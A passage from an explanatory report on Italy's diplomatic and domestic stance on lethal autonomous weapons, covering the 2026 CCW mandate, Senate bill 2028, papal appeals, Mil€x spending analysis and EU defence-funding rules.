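By November Italy was apparently asking for much more. According to Cavalli, the Network relayed a provisional count by Stop Killer Robots that listed Italy among the countries that wanted to negotiate a binding instrument within a year. Italy was also open to mixed instruments, presumably texts with both binding and non-binding parts. Except for its openness to mixed instruments, Italy's position matched what Stop Killer Robots had asked governments to support in August.

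The evidence is third-hand, and a campaign benefits from counting as many supporters as it can. But the claim fits Italy's support for a protocol since 2024. The main change is the one-year deadline, since Italy's earlier statements said a protocol should come "eventually".

The conference did not adopt that plan. On 21 November, after a night of negotiations, the states agreed to spend two years working out an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (translated). Farge reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that delegates argued for hours over a few words. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told her the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

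The Network called the mandate "watered down" (translated) because more than 95 states had been ready for a treaty. Vignarca does not seem to have commented publicly on the outcome or on Italy's positions in the 2026 talks. Van Rooijen, speaking for the international coalition, said delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk.

The Swiss government took the opposite view, calling the agreement "a significant step forward" (translated) for humanitarian disarmament, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). It emphasised that all the main military powers had accepted the need for an instrument. Switzerland was partly judging its own work, since its ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the conference and drew up the mandate with a Peruvian colleague, Elmer Schialer Salcedo. But the Swiss government admitted that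 most states had wanted a binding instrument and that the main work still lay ahead.

Both views have some merit. Under the old mandate, the experts could only formulate elements of an instrument, whereas states now have to work out the instrument itself by a set date. In exchange, they left its legal form until the end, so a government that opposes binding law can take part for two years and still veto it on the last day. The campaign's central demand is a binding treaty, so it can fairly call the result "watered down".

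### Who blocked a stronger mandate

Cavalli blames the United States and Russia. Farge also blames Israel, as does Haski (2026) in *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l'umanità*. Farge gives Russia the largest role because it fought over both procedure and substance. The Swiss government, which had just brokered an agreement among all these countries, blamed no one and cited the consensus rule. These accounts are compatible, because the list of culprits depends on whether a writer counts every government that objected or only the most obstructive.

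Haski also suspects that China is just as reluctant to accept limits but can protect its image as a leader of the global South as long as Russia and the United States block them. He gives no evidence from the negotiations, but his guess is plausible. China joined the supporters of a ban in 2018 but told campaigners that it meant a ban on use, which would have left it free to develop the weapons.

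The numbers vary more. The Network's figure was more than 95 states, while Farge reports that around 100 wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable. Haski writes that more than 100 wanted to ban the weapons, but this exaggerates what many of them sought, because the leading proposals combined bans with regulation. The coalition's August count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument is higher, probably because it includes countries that supported one in principle without demanding immediate negotiations. If the 95 or 100 states were all members of the CCW, roughly three-quarters of the members wanted more than they got.

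Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, as Vignarca had recommended in 2023. Italy prefers the CCW. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, it praised the convention for combining diplomatic, legal and military expertise, and in September 2026 it called the convention "the natural forum" for autonomous weapons. If these two years of talks fail, Italy may have to choose between pursuing the treaty it has asked for elsewhere and keeping the talks in the CCW.

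### The military exemptions in AI law

Italy can restrict its own armed forces without waiting for an agreement in Geneva, but so far its AI legislation does not do so. Article 6 of Law 132 of 2025, the national law on artificial intelligence, excludes the armed forces' national defence activities. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems for exclusively military use. Cavalli calls this "a double gap" (translated) and blames the government for the gap in Italian law.

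Despite this gap, the armed forces are still bound by humanitarian law and the duty to review new weapons. The EU's lawmakers explained the exclusion in the Act's preamble, where they wrote that public international law was the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This makes the lack of a treaty more important, because the EU left the subject to a body of law that has no specific rules on autonomous weapons.

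The exemptions are consistent with Italy's position in Geneva. A government can exempt its military from a law designed mainly for civilian technology and still want an international treaty on weapons. A separate military law that allowed the weapons Italy wants to ban would be harder to defend, and Cavalli believes the government has now proposed one.

### Senate bill 2028

On 10 September 2026, three days after Italy's speech to the preparatory meeting in Geneva, the government presented the Senate with bill number 2028, on national defence capability. Article 5 sets rules for uncrewed military systems, including drones and ships. Cavalli argues that the bill already allows for "autonomous" machines, but that only an opposition amendment would require a human to decide whom to strike.

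The charge depends on what "autonomous" means. An aircraft that can fly a route and land by itself while a person makes every decision to fire has autonomy in navigation. The weapons Italy wants to ban or regulate have autonomy in targeting.

The wording Cavalli quotes appears to concern navigation. In the Senate research service's guide to the bill, the aircraft are under "remote or autonomous control" (translated), and uncrewed ships are under a naval officer's authority even when their *condotta* is "autonomous" (translated). *Condotta* can mean the handling of a vessel. Neither phrase mentions targets or authorises a machine to choose whom to attack, so they do not show that Italy is contradicting its position in Geneva.

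They don't rule out autonomous targeting either. Making an officer responsible for an uncrewed ship ensures that someone is accountable for it, which is part of what the campaign means by meaningful human control. But the officer could be accountable without deciding on each use of force. Engineers could also add targeting software to a drone that already navigates by itself. A law on uncrewed systems would be an obvious place to forbid autonomous targeting.

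Peppe De Cristofaro, Ilaria Cucchi and Tino Magni, the three senators from the opposition Greens and Left Alliance who hosted the campaigners in January, have tabled amendments to exclude weapons that can select and strike targets without meaningful human control. Their wording is almost the same as the campaign's. If parliament accepted the amendments, Italy would have a national rule whatever happened in Geneva, much like the national moratoria proposed in the 2013 dossier. The amendments do not include the separate ban on weapons aimed at people that the coalition also seeks.

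The senators also want parliamentary committees to give a binding opinion, by a two-thirds majority, on every new purchasing programme. This would be a much larger change, because governing parties without two-thirds of a committee's seats would need opposition votes to buy new equipment, even equipment with no autonomy in targeting. Cavalli writes that the government need only accept the amendments to match its statements in Geneva, but the first amendment alone would be enough. A minister could support human control over targeting and still reasonably refuse to give the opposition a veto over procurement.

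The government does not seem to have answered the amendments in public. Its best defence would probably be that article 5 deals with how uncrewed vehicles fly and sail, while humanitarian law and weapons reviews already govern how they attack. This is less convincing because Italy has spent years telling other governments that autonomous weapons need their own instrument. The government could also argue that a national ban would bind Italy before it bound any of its possible enemies. That is a reason to seek reciprocal limits, but it does not explain why Italy should keep the option of using weapons that it believes cannot comply with the laws of war.

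In early December 2026 the bill was still at its first reading, before the Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee. The Chamber of Deputies would also have to approve it before it could become law.

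## The Pope's appeal to the G7 and the dispute over arms spending

On 14 June 2024 Pope Francis asked the G7 leaders, meeting at Borgo Egnazia in Puglia, to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. ANSA (2024) reported that he was the first pope to attend a G7 summit and gave his main point in English as "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". In the Vatican's Italian text, *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo* (2024), he said that governments should start by introducing "ever greater and meaningful human control" (translated).

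The campaign uses almost the same phrase, but Francis presented human control as a first step towards a ban, whereas the coalition's proposed treaty would use it to decide which weapons to ban. He asked for a ban only on using the weapons, although he also wanted governments to rethink developing them.

The Pope based his argument on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine chooses among options by applying fixed criteria or statistical inference, while a person can also decide, which takes practical wisdom. Better software would not overcome this objection, because it would only choose more accurately. A critic could reply that a frightened soldier who fires within half a second also shows little practical wisdom. The distinction is more convincing for commanders, who often have time to think.

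The G7 leaders did not take up the ban. In their communiqué they recognised the need for a framework for responsible military use of AI and encouraged more states to endorse a political declaration on the subject. That declaration is not legally binding and bans no weapons.

A week later, the Vatican's newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano, returned to the Pope's warning in *AI that kills* (2024), which described the war in Gaza as "a dramatic warning" about military AI. Vignarca had used the same example in December 2023, but neither he nor the Network seems to have published a response to the Pope's speech.

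### What Civil 7 asked the G7 to do

Vignarca was already trying to influence the same summit through Civil 7 (C7), the G7's official civil-society forum, which that year brought together more than 700 organisations from around 70 countries. He and Emily Molinari of the International Peace Bureau coordinated its working group on peace, common security and nuclear disarmament.

Civil 7 (2024) issued a communiqué before the summit urging governments to "act swiftly" to expand treaties on new military technologies, including AI, cyber warfare, space weapons and drones. At Sapienza six months earlier, Vignarca had proposed adding autonomous weapons to the forum's requests. The communiqué did include them, but its chapter on peace names lethal autonomous weapons only in a footnote and demands neither a ban on them nor meaningful human control. The Pope's request was much more specific.

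The forum was more direct about money. It asked the G7 to cut military spending and arms production, invest in diplomacy and human security instead, and stop the military sector from funding political parties and election campaigns. In a short statement printed under his name, Vignarca wrote that rising military budgets and militarisation had produced "a world increasingly at war", and that the G7 should put disarmament first.

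He may have cause and effect partly reversed. Governments also spend more because wars break out, and the communiqué condemns Russia's war of aggression in Ukraine. His claim would be easier to defend if it described a spiral in which each country's arms purchases alarm its neighbours into buying more.

### The Vatican's later positions

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, representing the Holy See, told the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva in August 2024 that states urgently needed a "solid legally binding instrument" (translated) to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Periódico Avenida (2024). He wanted an immediate moratorium on their development and use until states had one. This went further than Francis's speech and was more urgent than Italy's position that the talks should "eventually" produce a protocol.

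Balestrero also welcomed the draft text's references to appropriate control and human judgment, but he asked for clarification of both terms, whose meaning was a problem for everyone else in Geneva too.

Pope Leo XIV maintained this position in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. He wrote that lethal decisions must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Leo also wanted responsibility defined at every stage, from designing a system to relying on it for a decision. The Italian campaigners had raised the same concern in 2013. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, used the encyclical to press undecided states before the November Review Conference.

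### What papal support can do for the campaign

The Italian campaign is well placed to use the popes' words. The Network has several Catholic member groups, and Archbishop Paglia spoke at its Senate meeting in January 2026. The Church may also help the campaign reach conservatives, because a minister in a right-wing government can dismiss a Green senator more easily than a pope. Most of the Italian politicians who have recently taken up the cause are on the left.

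Many Italians share the Church's moral objection. *Technology and Conflict*, a September 2025 report by the Italian ethical investment company Etica Funds, cites a poll that Ipsos carried out for Stop Killer Robots in 2020–21. Of the Italians who opposed autonomous weapons, 68 per cent said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Only 42 per cent mentioned accountability and 29 per cent technical failure. The report suggests that concern has since moved towards practical risks, citing Archivio Disarmo's 2025 survey. But the two pollsters asked different questions, so the change may not be real.

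Papal support has done little to move the governments that object to a treaty. Francis held six or seven bilateral meetings at the 2024 summit, including one with President Joe Biden, according to Lombardo and Bresolin (2024) in La Stampa. In November 2026, under a different president, the United States was one of the three countries that Haski blamed for preventing a ban. Italy's government, by contrast, already supports a protocol, and a minister can answer a general appeal for human control by saying that Italy already has it. The popes could be more useful there on domestic questions, such as whether Senate bill 2028 should forbid autonomous targeting.

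### Mil€x and the military budget

*Più armi, più spesa*, an article in the Catholic weekly Famiglia Cristiana, also publicised the campaigners' estimate that NATO's new spending target could cost Italy nearly €500 billion by 2035. The estimate comes from Mil€x, the observatory that Vignarca co-founded. Mil€x publishes its reports in its own name, so they cannot be quoted as his personal views.

NATO members have promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for the military itself and 1.5 per cent for broader security. Osservatorio Mil€x's *Annuario Mil€x 2026* (2026) puts Italy's extra cost at about €498 billion over ten years. A year earlier, the Osservatorio had estimated €445 billion.

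The latest annual figures come from Mil€x's analysis of the 2027 budget, reported in Sky TG24's *Manovra 2027, l'analisi* (2026). Mil€x expects military spending to exceed €40 billion for the first time, up 18 per cent from the nearly €34 billion forecast for 2026. The defence ministry's own budget would rise from €32.4 billion to €38.8 billion. Weapons spending, including the industry ministry's share, would rise from €13.2 billion to €17.2 billion, making up more than half of the total increase.

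To calculate its totals, Mil€x starts with the defence ministry's budget and subtracts money for non-military work. L'Indipendente's *Nel 2026 l'Italia spenderà 34 miliardi per le spese militari* (2025) gives the example of €503 million for Carabinieri who protect forests, farming and the environment. Mil€x then adds military costs listed elsewhere, including more than €3 billion a year for weapons in the industry ministry's budget.

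Mil€x puts Italy's 2026 military spending at 1.46 per cent of GDP, but in March 2026 NATO certified a figure of 2.01 per cent. Mil€x attributes the difference to reclassification, because the NATO count now includes items such as pensions and Carabinieri with non-military duties. Economists at the Catholic University in Milan raised similar doubts in the Osservatorio sui Conti Pubblici Italiani's *La spesa militare sale nel 2025 ma non si sa perché*, which noted that spending under Italy's own definition rose only modestly in 2025 and that other NATO countries may also have reclassified expenses to reach 2 per cent.

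Pensions are a real cost of maintaining an army, so the wider definition is not necessarily wrong, but counting them gives Italy no new military capability. Mil€x's narrower measure is more useful for tracking rearmament, and its forecasts are, if anything, likely to be too low. The defence ministry's 2025 budget began at €31.3 billion and ended at €35.5 billion.

These totals don't measure how much Italy spends on autonomous weapons. Most of the money goes to other things, and it is impossible to tell from a drone's price whether its software can choose a target. The figures are indirectly relevant to the treaty because the campaigners predicted in 2013 that governments would find it hard to give up weapons they had already invested in. Mil€x describes how this can happen with conventional programmes. The expected cost of designing GCAP, a fighter that Italy is developing with Britain and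 Japan, has risen from €2 billion to €18.6 billion. Parliament approved the increases in stages, without a full review of the programme.

Mil€x wants parliament to have a binding say on purchases above a certain value, with independent advice on costs and alternatives. This is narrower than the opposition senators' proposal for a two-thirds vote on every new programme, and a government could accept it more easily. Mil€x also says that training and maintenance receive too little money and calls for explicit funding of cyber defence, so it does not want to cut everything.

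That last request is awkward for the government, which has used the threat from hackers to justify military investment. *Spese militari, tra riarmo e cyberdifesa* (Cavalli, 2026) cites Mil€x's finding that funding for the defence ministry's four cyber programmes is falling from €70 million to €50 million a year.

### The arms industry and autonomy

Vignarca does not seem to have published a detailed view of what Leonardo, Italy's largest arms maker, stands to gain from autonomous weapons. But the Network's forerunner, Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, criticised the company in 2020, when General Luciano Carta became its president. Carta had directed Italy's foreign intelligence agency, which advises on arms export licences, and the group objected that he would now be promoting the same kind of sales he had helped to control.

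Osservatorio Mil€x's *L’influenza dell’industria militare sull’agenda politica italiana della difesa* (2026) describes other moves between the state and arms companies. Its most prominent example is Guido Crosetto, who was a junior defence minister from 2008 to 2011. He became president of the arms industry's trade association in 2014, also advised Leonardo, and returned to government as defence minister in October 2022. When he was appointed, he said he had resigned from his industry posts and would wind up his consultancies. Mil€x treats the case as evidence that Italy's conflict-of-interest rules are too weak, an argument that does not depend on whether he acted improperly.

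Leonardo and its competitors also depend heavily on public money, so they have an interest in what the state buys. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Eyes on Leonardo, 41% of Mimit's industrial funds allocated to defence* reports that about €10.3 billion of the industry ministry's funds will go to defence between 2026 and 2028.

A company can want to sell uncrewed systems without opposing a treaty. It can build them and leave every decision to fire to a person. It could even welcome clear international rules, because it would then know which products it could sell. To show that Italian firms were resisting a treaty, campaigners would need a lobbying paper, a public statement or testimony from officials. Italy's complaint in March that the Geneva draft might constrain research would suit manufacturers, but it does not show that any of them asked for it.

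Such evidence could be hard to find even if it existed. Italy has no national law on lobbying, and Mil€x reports that the defence ministry keeps no register of contacts with lobbyists. A lack of documents is therefore weak evidence about the industry's position.

The armed forces have good reasons to want uncrewed systems. They can send a drone or an uncrewed ship where they would not want to risk a crew, and software can process sensor data faster than a person. Staffing may be another reason. Famiglia Cristiana's *Italia* reports that the Italian forces are short of personnel, and Sky TG24's *Manovra 2027, le misure su sicurezza e Difesa* lists larger forces, a military reserve and new technologies among the government's aims. The Ministero della Difesa's *Documento Programmatico Pluriennale 2025-2027* (2025) links greater effectiveness to keeping up with technological trends.

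Mil€x objects that recent plans justify several major programmes by their benefits for jobs and Italian industry before explaining the military need. Jobs are a legitimate concern for a government, but they are a poor reason to choose one weapon over another. The military arguments are stronger, but only the one about speed requires a machine to select its own targets.

### The investor statement

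In 2025 the campaign also sought support from the financial sector. Stop Killer Robots and Etica Funds' *Support the Investor Statement on Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* asks institutional investors to sign a call for governments to negotiate a treaty. The treaty would guarantee human control over the use of force and prohibit machines that target people. The statement does not ask signatories to sell shares in arms companies or question those companies about their products.

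According to the accompanying explanation of the coalition's idea of human control, a treaty should ban weapons if users cannot limit where or how long they operate, or if the type of target could change during a mission without a person's approval. For other autonomous weapons, users would have to understand both the system and the place where they planned to use it well enough to predict its effects. Negotiators could test this, although they would still have to agree on how accurate the predictions must be.

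The published statement includes a link for signing but no list of signatories, so its influence is hard to judge. Etica gives up little by supporting it, since its funds have never invested in arms companies. A signature from a large Leonardo shareholder would mean more. Etica also sells ethical funds and labels both the statement and its longer report as marketing, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the cause, though this does not make its arguments wrong.

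In a quotation for Etica Funds' report, Vignarca warned that an algorithm could make decisions about human life so fast "that human control and verification is impossible". He said there was still a chance "to keep Pandora's box closed", provided that governments had the political will. Elsewhere, the report says that autonomous weapons are already in use in real operations. Vignarca again put it more cautiously, saying that military developers had come "extremely close" to fully automated attacks.

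The report is also unclear about how permanent a ban should be. In its chapter on ethics, it argues that even a perfectly reliable weapon would violate human dignity by reducing people to data. In its conclusion, it calls for a prohibition "at least until" developers can prove that the systems respect humanitarian law, responsibility and dignity. If the ethical argument is right, no developer could ever prove that a system respects dignity, so the ban would be permanent. But a government that wanted to avoid a permanent commitment would probably read the conclusion as an offer of a temporary ban.

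### The European rule on funding

The European Union already has a limited financial ban of the kind that the investor statement leaves out. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development, may not finance lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow human control over selecting and engaging targets in attacks on people. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, explained this rule in April 2026 in reply to members of the European Parliament who had asked about autonomous weapons (Kubilius, 2026).

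The newer European Defence Industry Programme cannot finance lethal autonomous systems that operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control, or that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This test may be easier to satisfy than the Defence Fund's rule, because that rule refers specifically to control over targeting.

The Defence Fund's rule helps the campaign because it shows that European governments can write human control over targeting into binding law and apply it at the research stage. Italian diplomats who worry that a treaty would hold back technology could look at how firms have worked under the rule. But the rule does not cover attacks on vehicles or buildings. It also applies only to EU money, so Italy could still use its national budget to develop a weapon that the Defence Fund would refuse to finance.
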